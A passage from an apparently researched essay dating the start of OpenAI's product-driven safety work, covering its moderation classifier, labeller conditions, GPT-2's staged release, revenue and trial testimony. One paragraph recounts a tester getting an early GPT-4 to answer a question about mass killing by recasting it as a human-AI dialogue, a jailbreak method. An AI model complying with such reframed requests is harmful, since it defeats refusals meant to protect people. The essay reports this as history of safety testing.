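The scores in the last column come from a separate experiment, with a model trained on public text, artificial text and customers' text. They combine precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, across all possible thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Harassment was three times as common as hateful content in the random sample but scored about half as well, so rarity does not explain all the differences. Harassment may be harder to define. OpenAI's definition includes text that someone could use to "annoy individuals in real life", and whether text annoys someone depends heavily on who receives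 it.

OpenAI used GPT-3 to write examples where it still had too few. In one prompt, it requested a forum post about self-harm by a teenager's friend, with average spelling and the word "camera". Synthetic text also helped to correct a bias in early versions of the classifier, which had labeled the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI added 69,000 examples built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", where the subject was either a group of people or an object such as a "black blanket". The score for detecting hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

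Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective API, a well-known tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. On OpenAI's public test set, their classifier scored 0.80 to Perspective's 0.69 for hateful content and 0.74 to 0.52 for violence. On Jigsaw's test set, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories. Each tool did best on text labelled according to its own definitions, so the results reflect the definitions as much as the software. More convincing evidence for OpenAI's classifier is that it also did better on two outside tests of hateful content, from Twitter and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

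The new classifier still tended to give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay". Only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English, so the Romanian developer had no particular reason to expect better results. OpenAI did not report better accuracy across forty languages until a later version, from September 2024 (*Omni moderation information for developers*). As of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* and *Safety checks*, the free tool also classifies images, and OpenAI can block individual end users over suspicious biological or chemical requests and whole organisations for repeated violations.

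### Who labelled the data

Workers from outside companies labelled the classifier's training texts using OpenAI's definitions of harmful content. OpenAI met with them regularly to discuss ambiguous cases, and its own staff checked samples of their labels. OpenAI also split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and looked for labels that conflicted with the predictions of the model trained on the other half. If more than 30% of an audited sample of these labels were wrong, OpenAI had all the disputed texts relabelled.

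According to Markov and colleagues, the companies chose workers for their skill and willingness, counsellors vetted them and explained the risks beforehand, and the workers had access to mental health support and could leave at any time. The paper does not name the companies or the countries.

Workers in Kenya gave a much harsher account of similar work. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, whose Kenyan employees began labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence in November 2021. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts with Sama specified an hourly rate of $12.50. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, a figure Sama disputed, and some described lasting psychological harm. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months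 early. OpenAI confirmed to *TIME* that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. Their labels may also have been used for the Moderation endpoint, since the dates and subjects fit, but Perrigo's report does not establish that.

Active learning probably made this job worse. Labellers would find something harmful in about one in thirty random samples of API traffic, compared with two in five of the selected samples. The method saves money and produces a better classifier because labellers see more of the worst material. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2022 that protecting the mental health of people who label toxic text was "an industry-wide challenge".

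### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good classifier produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. In March 2021, GPT-3 generated 4.5 billion words a day, which would be 15 million outputs if each were 300 words long. Suppose that 0.1% of them were harmful, and that a classifier caught 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. These percentages are invented because OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

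The classifier would catch 14,250 of the 15,000 harmful outputs each day. It would also wrongly flag 2% of the 14,985,000 harmless outputs, or 299,700, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful text is. The table shows the same classifier at two more rates from Markov and colleagues: 0.04% of prompts included self-harm, and 3.4% of random samples fell into any harmful category.

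| Share of outputs that are harmful | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 5,700 | 299,880 | about 2% |
| 0.1% | 14,250 | 299,700 | about 5% |
| 3.4% | 484,500 | 289,800 | about 63% |

In the middle case, staff would have to read 313,950 flags every day. At one minute per flag, this would take about 650 people working eight-hour shifts, more than six times the company's entire staff in March 2019. Most of the flagged text would be harmless. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to less than 0.1% for even half the flags to be correct. A stricter threshold could lower the rate, but the classifier would then miss more harmful text.

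How OpenAI could reasonably respond to a flag therefore depended on how much harm a mistake would do. If an application responds to a flag by asking GPT-3 for another completion, a 2% false alarm rate is a small nuisance, and no person needs to read anything. The content filter was meant to work this way. Closing a customer's account may ruin a business, so it requires much better evidence than a single flag.

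Counting flags by account is one way to get better evidence. An honest customer who generates 100 outputs a day would get about two false flags on average, so an account with 30 deserves a closer look. This works less well when the false alarms have a common cause. A Romanian application might get 30 flags every day for using an ordinary word, so a person would still have to check before OpenAI took action.

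### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

After almost two years of running the API, OpenAI said it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code, but said that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. For example, it found people promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies. It admitted it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. Robin had similarly told Shevlane that OpenAI was "ahead of the curve" on political content but "somewhat surprised" by what players of the game AI Dungeon wrote.

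OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. If so, that is a strong argument for dating the start of its product-driven safety work to 2020, because the API would have changed what OpenAI knew as well as what it had to do.

The best support for the claim is the technical paper published five months later. Markov and colleagues trained classifiers on different kinds of data and tested them on text from the API. With about 90,000 public examples, the score for self-harm was 0.063. Adding the 69,000 artificial examples raised it only to 0.086, but adding 60,000 labelled examples from customers raised it to 0.621. Public datasets consisted largely of short texts from places such as Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas API prompts were much longer and often contained worked examples, a difference OpenAI could hardly have known about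 before it had customers.

The classifier's history also complicates the 2020 date. The API created the need for a good classifier in June 2020, but the classifier depended on text that customers took months to produce. OpenAI did not release the classifier until August 2022.

The claim about kinds of misuse is weaker. OpenAI's June 2020 launch post had already named spam as a reason for cutting off a customer. Only the amount of spam could have been a surprise, and OpenAI gave no figures for it.

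OpenAI found spam where it had expected influence operations, but this does not show that influence operations were rare. Spammers are easy to catch because they send large amounts of similar text. A careful propagandist might use GPT-3 much as Porr did, to write a few well-chosen articles that look like anyone else's. OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and the people it feared most also had the strongest reason to avoid detection.

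In the March 2022 post, OpenAI was also judging its own decision to sell access, and it published very little that an outsider could use to check its conclusion. The "hundreds of actors" it mentioned could have been a large share of the API's customers or a tiny one. OpenAI did not disclose how many flags the classifiers had raised, how many were false, or how long an abuser typically went unnoticed. It said only that it was "actively exploring" ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

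Shevlane partly agreed with OpenAI about the limits of research. He observed that in most studies of GPT-3's risks, researchers started from the fact that it produces text and worked out what harm text could do. Even the risks they called "observed", he noted, had usually appeared in experiments rather than in society. He wanted researchers to start from the applications people had built, some of which used GPT-3 for searching and sorting and generated little text. To do that, they would need to know, for example, what share of requests came from customer service or from lawyers searching documents. OpenAI had been able to work out such figures since 2020, but in 2022 they were still not widely known.

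## The case for an earlier date: GPT-2 and the Microsoft agreement of 2019

OpenAI's staff spent most of 2019 looking for a way to publish GPT-2 without helping spammers and propagandists, and in July of that year the company agreed to let Microsoft commercialise some of its technology. Someone who prefers a date before 2020 can point to both the safety work and the plan for earning money, but would still need to show that the two were linked.

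### A plan for misuse in 2018

In February 2018, a year before OpenAI announced GPT-2, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Miles Brundage, then at the University of Oxford, was the first author, and Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI were co-authors. The paper considered how criminals, propagandists and governments might misuse AI over the next five years. One example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a fraudulent message for a particular victim. Learning enough about each victim takes time, which limits how many people an attacker can target, and the researchers expected AI to remove much of that limit.

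The researchers suggested that people working in sensitive areas should assess the risks before publishing. They also suggested that a developer could keep a system on its own servers, let customers use it remotely, limit how fast they used it and forbid malicious use in the terms of service. Companies already sold services such as image recognition this way, and the researchers thought the arrangement could also improve security. More than two years later, OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API with much the same arrangement, including rate limits.

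Two months later, OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published. It cited that passage when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, according to *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), a forum post that quotes the announcement. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### Four models in nine months

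AI researchers normally put a new model online when they publish the paper, so that others can check the results and build on them. Shevlane writes that this gives models a kind of "diplomatic immunity", meaning that other scientists judge them as contributions to knowledge and hardly anyone treats them as machines that could do damage. With GPT-2, OpenAI tried an alternative it called staged release.

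OpenAI had trained four versions of GPT-2, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI published the smallest first because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone in an email or automate abuse on social media.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published with it |
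|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The GPT-2 paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and the model's social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Each interval between releases gave OpenAI time to study the next version while the public used the smaller ones. OpenAI also hoped that people would meanwhile become a little more suspicious of what they read.

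The plan worked only as long as nobody else published an equivalent model. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later one of the leaders of EleutherAI, intended to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the results whatever OpenAI decided.

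### Access on conditions

While the larger versions of GPT-2 were still private, OpenAI shared them with four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily people fell for machine-written disinformation, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further on a narrow subject.

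OpenAI gave its partners a copy of the model, "a secure sampling interface," or both. The interface let partners request text from a larger version without having the model, so OpenAI was running something like the API on a tiny scale a year before it had a product.

The contract also looks familiar. Solaiman and colleagues printed a summary of its terms:

- The partner could use the model only for approved purposes, which OpenAI listed separately for each partner.
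- It could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially.
- It had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks.
- It had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

The contracts' approved uses, ban on giving third parties access and regular contact with OpenAI's staff all have counterparts in the API rules of September 2020. But the contracts were slow to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues wanted a system that could vet a participant once and then offer several models on the same terms. The API partly met this aim by applying one set of usage guidelines to every customer. Building such a system was probably part of the "unfinished business from GPT-2" that Robin mentioned to Shevlane.

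The resemblance is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI invented its safeguards in response to customers, since it had already worked out several of them for academics who paid nothing. But the 2019 contract prohibited commercial use, so OpenAI could turn away a fifth university without losing income. The API was meant for commercial use, and each developer OpenAI turned away in 2020 was a possible source of income.

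### What OpenAI looked for, and what it found

OpenAI also built software to detect GPT-2's writing. Half the texts in its tests were written by GPT-2, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple detector, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88% of the time with the smallest version of GPT-2 but only 74% with the largest. A stronger detector, based on a language model for analysing text called RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time with the largest version.

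Those figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. Half of the test texts came from GPT-2, so the tests did not measure how a detector performs when its target is rare, the problem that later made most flags on API traffic wrong. An adversary could also change the model. Another OpenAI method, which used GPT-2 to measure how predictable a text was, scored between 83% and 85%, but fell to 76% after the researchers trained the text-generating model further on Amazon reviews.

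The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and tried to detect the output with an existing detector, GROVER. It missed nearly all of the generated text but almost never flagged human writing. They reasoned that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have reason to suspect machine-generated text. Counting API flags by account relies on much the same reasoning.

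Cornell's results influenced the decision to release the largest model. In the first study, readers found hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the two larger versions, which was similar to real *New York Times* articles. A second study used stories generated without hand-picking, and the increase from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the increase from 355 million to 774 million. By the autumn, withholding the largest version therefore gave the public fairly little protection.

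OpenAI's staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that anyone had the skills or a serious plan to do so, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning had itself drawn the attention of some people interested in misusing the model. They acknowledged that they could not see what a government or a sophisticated criminal group might be doing in private.

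In the November report, Solaiman and colleagues observed that producing convincing messages in bulk with GPT-2 still took a lot of human supervision. They expected that somebody would therefore be tempted to build "a public-facing API for producing synthetic text at scale", which people with no technical skill could use. They called this a substantial threat and could not predict when it would arrive. Seven months later OpenAI launched a text-generating API of its own. Its policy staff had described the danger before the company had a customer, so the worry cannot have come from the product. After the launch, OpenAI had to manage every day a threat that its staff had expected to come from others.

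GPT-2 had many users in 2019, some of them commercial. Grammarly's researchers tested it for correcting grammar, Deep TabNine used it to complete code, and the game AI Dungeon ran on it. They could all download the model and use it as they liked, without paying OpenAI or needing its approval. The staged release was therefore not product-driven in the customer or operational sense, which leaves only the revenue motive.

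### OpenAI's need for money

OpenAI announced its capped-profit company 25 days after GPT-2. The new company could promise investors a return, and the cap left room for a very large one. A participant in the forum discussion *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans* calculated that someone who invested in 2019, at a valuation of $3 billion, would reach the cap of 100 times their stake only once OpenAI was worth $300 billion. Some critics called the cap a ploy, according to *OpenAI Under Fire* (2020), a newsletter's summary of Karen Hao's profile of the lab.

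For a few months, OpenAI promised returns without knowing where they would come from. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant writes that an interviewer asked Sam Altman in the spring of 2019 how OpenAI would earn money. Altman replied that it had "no current plans to make revenue" and had made investors a "soft promise" that it would one day build a generally intelligent system and ask the system how to pay them back. The audience laughed, but Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant it.

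When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment on 22 July 2019, it said it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI called building a product "the most obvious way to cover costs" but rejected the idea because it "would mean changing our focus". Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology and that licensing was meant to pay for its work on AGI. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would have to deploy AGI "safely and securely", but it described no safeguards for the technologies it planned to license in the meantime.

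Microsoft's $1 billion was also tiny compared with what OpenAI thought it would need, according to Vanian (2019) in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

Hao's article appeared the following February, after nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees and others who knew the lab. *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* (2020), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage that readers argued about most. In that passage, Hao wrote that fierce competitiveness and "mounting pressure for ever more funding" had eroded the lab's founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration. She also reported that Altman had told employees privately that OpenAI had to make money in order to do research, and not the other way round.

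Several people in the forum discussion thought the article was unfair. One agreed with Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, that it had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify it. That criticism concerns whether OpenAI had betrayed its ideals, which is a matter of judgement. It has little bearing on OpenAI's need for money, which its own leaders had described in public. OpenAI had a motive to earn revenue by the summer of 2019 at the latest.

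### Did the need for money produce the caution?

Hao wrote that funding pressure made OpenAI more secretive, but she did not connect it with more safety work. Outsiders can mistake secrecy for safety, because withholding a model looks the same whether the lab wants to protect the public or an asset. This raises the question of which motive OpenAI had with GPT-2.

OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a month after the agreement with Microsoft and the largest version in November 2019, and Microsoft's competitors could then use both for free. If OpenAI had held the model back in order to have something to sell, the agreement should have made it more protective. Replicas had probably reduced the model's commercial value by then, so OpenAI may have given up little revenue by releasing it, but it is still hard to find a revenue motive in the release. In 2020, by contrast,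 OpenAI kept GPT-3, sold access to it and licensed it to Microsoft.

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for publicity. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that many academic researchers considered the warnings overblown or disingenuous and that some asked whether it was all a stunt. OpenAI had given critics more reason for suspicion by letting a few news outlets try a demonstration of a model it would not release. Even a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who agreed with the decision to wait disliked the air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release".

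The charge of seeking publicity fits the announcement much better than it fits the following nine months. The work in that period included negotiating contracts with universities, testing detectors and reading extremist forums, which were unlikely to attract quick press coverage. Hao herself reported that staff saw the decision as a careful experiment, reached after a series of internal debates. They accepted that it might be slight overkill for GPT-2 but wanted a precedent for more dangerous research. Some people at OpenAI may still have enjoyed the headlines or seen their value to a company about to look for investors.

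Merchant makes a broader version of the argument. He thinks a reputation for building "safe" AI served OpenAI's business interests from its launch in 2015 by attracting goodwill and idealistic, talented researchers whom Google might otherwise have hired. If he is right, some of OpenAI's safety work had a commercial motive from the beginning. But a motive that was present all along cannot explain why the work changed in 2019 or 2020. It would also explain public statements about safety better than it would explain a four-weekly progress report from the University of Oregon.

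The case for 2019 relies on GPT-2 as proof that serious work against misuse came before the API, and on the Microsoft agreement as proof that commercial motives did too. Yet the more sincere OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was, the less it had to do with revenue. If the caution was mainly marketing, it was product-driven in a loose sense, but a poor example of safety work. The evidence favours sincerity, which supports the part of the dividing-line claim that little safety work was product-driven before June 2020, but weakens the part that the API caused the change, since OpenAI had already tried out approved uses, restricted access and automated detection without any product to protect.

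### The dispute of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI explained its approach to GPT-2 in a post titled *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that if AGI comes suddenly, a lab can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and that it had done this with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected AGI to develop gradually and preferred "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards as it goes.

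Brundage, who had joined OpenAI after the 2018 report and later led its policy research, had left the company by then. He had helped decide how to release GPT-2, and he objected on X that the release "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed" iterative deployment. OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and he recalled many security experts thanking it for the caution. He said none of this had rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. Nolan reports that Brundage praised most of the post but feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

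The disagreement affects when we date the start of product-driven safety work. On Brundage's account, OpenAI was already learning from release in 2019, and the API continued the practice with better tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-2 was practice for a different kind of event and learning from real use began later, which would make the API a much bigger break from earlier work.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by citing fake news, impersonation and online abuse, which a mediocre text generator could cause without any sudden leap to AGI. They also described using lessons from the smaller versions to decide whether to release the larger ones. OpenAI's version has some support, because staff told Hao that they were partly setting a precedent for later, more dangerous models. But a lab can prepare for stronger models without believing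 that they will arrive overnight. Brundage was also defending his own work, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in 2025 in portraying its most cautious release as an overreaction.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discussing the 2025 post with Nolan, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. This limits the continuity Brundage described. GPT-2 met the condition fairly well, since each version had less than three times as many parameters as the one before, but the step to GPT-3 was far larger. When OpenAI opened the API, its staff could reuse the contracts, the detectors and the habit of watching for abuse, but they had only weak evidence about what people would do with the new model.

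## The case for a later date: the move to mass products in 2022

The GPT-3 API was a small business. OpenAI restricted who could use it for its first seventeen months, and its sales covered very little of what the company spent. ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, reached 100 million users within two months, according to GeekWire. People who prefer a date around 2022 can accept that the API led OpenAI to write rules and review applications, but they argue that it was too small to have been a main force behind the company's safety work.

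### How small the business was

Revenue figures for the first two years are unreliable. Telangana Today reported that OpenAI's revenue in 2020 was $3.48 million and attributed the low number to the pandemic. The figure matches the total in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, which covers only the nonprofit. Donations made up $2.66 million of it, and the rest was investment income and other items. Most of OpenAI's staff worked for the capped-profit company that year, and the nonprofit had only 11 employees, so its return can't be used to estimate API sales. Telangana Today also reported revenue of $34 million for 2021 but cited no source.

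The first usable revenue figure is for 2022. *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of $28 million that year and lost about $540 million. OpenAI did not yet charge for ChatGPT, so that revenue came from the API and the company's other business. If both numbers are right, revenue covered about 5% of OpenAI's costs.

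| Year | Revenue | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No reliable figure | Tens of thousands of requests for API access by September |
| 2021 | No reliable figure | Tens of thousands of developers by March |
| 2022 | $28 million | More than 1.5 million people using DALL·E by September |
| 2023 | About $80 million a month by August | 100 million ChatGPT users by about the end of January |

OpenAI's DALL·E model makes images from written descriptions. The user count comes from PulseAugur's *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, opens API for developers*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's announcement.

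By August 2023 OpenAI was earning nearly three times as much in a month as it had in the whole of 2022. Estimates for the end of 2023 use annualised revenue, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, put the annualised figure at $1.6 billion. OpenAI's finance chief later gave $2 billion, according to Sherwood News, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) uses the same figure. At either figure, OpenAI was earning roughly 60 to 70 times as much a month as it had on average in 2022. Most of the later money came from the public. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of its $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported from documents seen by the *New York Times*.

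The staff grew too. Steven Adler, who joined OpenAI in December 2020, recalled in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company then had about 180 people, around 30 of them on the applied team. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That is more than OpenAI's entire staff six months after the API launched.

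That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the whole company grew after ChatGPT. If safety staff grew no faster than the rest of OpenAI, product demand may have had the same influence as before, but over more people. Settling this would require knowing what share of staff worked on safety each year, which OpenAI has not published.

### Safeguards inside the model

A better argument for the later date is that OpenAI's reviews and filters of 2020 were all added around a finished model. Customers' needs had almost no influence on GPT-3 itself, because OpenAI had at first seen it as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system" and had filtered its training data less than it might have.

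By March 2022, OpenAI had built classifiers to detect prohibited content and used them to filter the text for its later models before training. It also developed measures of toxicity to check the effect of the filtering, and warned that filtering could itself introduce harmful biases. The classifiers enforced the content policy OpenAI had written for its API, so the product now influenced how OpenAI made its models as well as who could use them.

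Adler said that OpenAI trained safer behaviour into its models, and so took over much of the filtering it had first left to developers. ChatGPT took this further because there was no outside developer between OpenAI and the user, so the company had little choice but to do the filtering itself.

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in the months before ChatGPT came out. He recalled that a version meant to refuse prohibited requests did so when a tester asked how to kill the most people possible, but answered when the tester wrote the same question into a dialogue between a human and an AI. Labenz found ChatGPT's refusals much better, although people soon found ways around those too. This is one tester's impression, but it suggests that OpenAI put considerable work into refusals at about the time it was preparing a public release. Adler added that OpenAI did not consider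 GPT-4 ready, partly because it lacked safety measures, and so launched ChatGPT with a weaker model.

However, OpenAI does not seem to have known that it was preparing a mass product. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a "research preview" that people took up "on a scale that no one predicted". Two of OpenAI's board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said in their depositions that they found out about the launch from Twitter. If OpenAI did not expect 100 million users, their needs could only have driven safety work done after the launch on 30 November 2022. Earlier work may have served the API, DALL·E or a modest chatbot experiment. On this argument, the dividing line belongs in 2023.

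### The end of the waiting list

OpenAI had already made a large change to the API a year before ChatGPT. Until November 2021, developers had to wait for OpenAI to review them before they could even experiment with GPT-3, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). From 18 November, anyone in a supported country could sign up and start immediately.

The change applied only to experimenting. For almost another year, OpenAI continued to review applications before they went live. The nonprofit also reported on its tax return, which its chief operating officer had signed under penalty of perjury three days before the change, that OpenAI reviewed every application. The review is therefore one of the few safeguards of the period with stronger evidence than a company blog post.

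After opening access, OpenAI published new content guidelines. Its earlier rules had mostly covered types of application, such as chatbots and social media post generators. The new ones prohibited users from knowingly generating nine kinds of text, each briefly defined: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware. The violence category, for example, covered text that glorified violence or celebrated suffering, so a crime novel could still be allowed.

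OpenAI banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. It said it intended to allow some adult content as its filters improved. What customers could do therefore depended on the quality of a classifier, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve it, since a better one would let the company permit more uses.

One argument for the later date is that, before the move to mass products, safety concerns held the product back more than the product prompted safety work. Bakz Awan, who made YouTube videos about GPT-3, thought so at the time. In *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021), he said the company had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it" and deserved praise for giving up the money. By early 2023, in contrast, ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, and OpenAI, because it had run out of computing capacity, had turned away 50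 million people who tried to sign up.

But the waiting list also counts against a date of 2022. OpenAI said it ended the list after gaining confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. It must have done the work behind this confidence between June 2020 and November 2021, when the business was still small. With tens of thousands of developers waiting for access, OpenAI had a good reason to build safeguards even if few of them were paying yet.

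OpenAI followed the same steps with DALL·E in September 2022, when it removed the waiting list and credited better safety systems and lessons from real use, as VentureBeat reported. Stability AI had released a rival image model, Stable Diffusion, as open source the month before, and Midjourney had opened its own in July. OpenAI may well have improved its safeguards by then, but competition had also given it a reason to open DALL·E to everyone.

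### The revenue target of 2022

The clearest sign of stronger commercial pressure in 2022 comes from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships. Court filings in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI founder, include a transcript of her deposition. According to GeekWire, which read more than 200 of the documents, Murati wrote in notes at the time that the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Sam Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed OpenAI to reach that target to justify their next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation and its business with large companies.

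If The Information's $28 million figure is right, OpenAI fell far short of the target, unless the two numbers measure different things. Microsoft still invested the $10 billion in January 2023, after ChatGPT's success.

Given the target, a revenue motive can be strong even while revenue is small. An API that covers only 5% of a company's costs matters a great deal if ten billion dollars depends on its growth. This supports the case for 2022, but it would also support an earlier date, and the filings contain evidence for one. In February 2021, while negotiating an investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

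Neither document mentions safety. OpenAI hired salespeople to reach its target, and Murati's notes, as GeekWire describes them, don't connect the money with filters or reviews. The documents are also a partial record, because Musk's side selected them to support its case.

### Rosie Campbell's testimony

The lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders, and on 7 May Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company from 2021 to 2024. Campbell testified that during those years OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. (The jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.)

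This partly supports the later date. If OpenAI was still mainly a research organisation when Campbell arrived, the API had not turned it into a product company within a year of its launch. But the testimony describes a gradual change, with no particular break in 2022, and Campbell was not at OpenAI in 2020 to see what the launch changed.

Campbell's testimony also describes a different effect of the product, which is that its growth crowded out safety work. Campbell belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which considered the risks of AGI, including the concentration of power in a few companies. The Superalignment team worked on keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. OpenAI had dissolved both teams by the end of 2024, and Campbell left because the company offered no other job in which to continue the work. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products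 required a great deal of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

Kolter, whom OpenAI called, disagreed about the company's priorities. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he told the jury. He listed teams working on guardrails, preparedness, model policy and investigations. Each witness clearly favored one side, but their facts are compatible. OpenAI could employ more people to make its products safe while closing teams focused on AGI. In that case, product demand would have driven deployment safety more strongly after 2022 while giving less support to other safety work.

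### When the teams began

Adler's job counts against the view that product-driven safety work started only around 2022. OpenAI hired him in December 2020 to manage its product safety processes, reporting to Murati, and he was leading that work by spring 2021. He had to decide with other teams which uses OpenAI would accept, how to define them in a policy, how to detect violations by customers, and how to respond.

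Adler inherited rules against particular uses, such as illegal surveillance, but no content policy on matters such as erotica or racial violence. The existing content filter was, in his words, "really, really inaccurate". One of his first projects was to adjust the confidence level at which the filter labelled a text, which made it better at enforcing the rules and less of a nuisance to customers. He then worked on a replacement filter and eventually on the Moderation endpoint of 2022, with less engineering time than he would have liked. Adler was recalling his own work several years later, but the rules and filters that survive from 2020 and 2021 fit his description.

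The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, is harder to date. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported Murati's testimony about what appears to be this board, which reviewed new models before release. Murati said Altman had told her, falsely, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023. If both accounts refer to the same incident, the board was operating by then, but the testimony does not establish when it began or who led it.

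| Kind of work | Under way by | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Review of customers' applications | September 2020 | OpenAI stopped requiring approval in October 2022 |
| Management of product safety | December 2020 | Adler moved to preparing GPT-4 for release |
| Filtering of the model's output | April 2021 | The Moderation endpoint followed in August 2022 |
| Use of policy classifiers to filter training data | March 2022 | |
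| Review of new models by a safety board | Probably November 2023 | |

These are the earliest dates with clear evidence, and some of the work may have begun sooner. Still, the dates differ between the first three rows, which concern other companies' use of GPT-3, and the last two, which concern what OpenAI itself trained and released. A date around 2022 is plausible for the last two rows but at least a year too late for the first three, even though that work later expanded.

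Not every safeguard grew with the product. OpenAI stopped reviewing each application, its most laborious safeguard, only weeks before it released ChatGPT. According to Adler, its policies also became more permissive over the years, partly because better tools let it draw finer distinctions and partly because of competition. When a rival allowed some use without a guardrail, that was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too, because the extra harm from one more company doing the same seemed small. Adler worried that if every company reasoned this way, they would keep undercutting one another's safeguards.

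## The case against a single date: alignment research and InstructGPT

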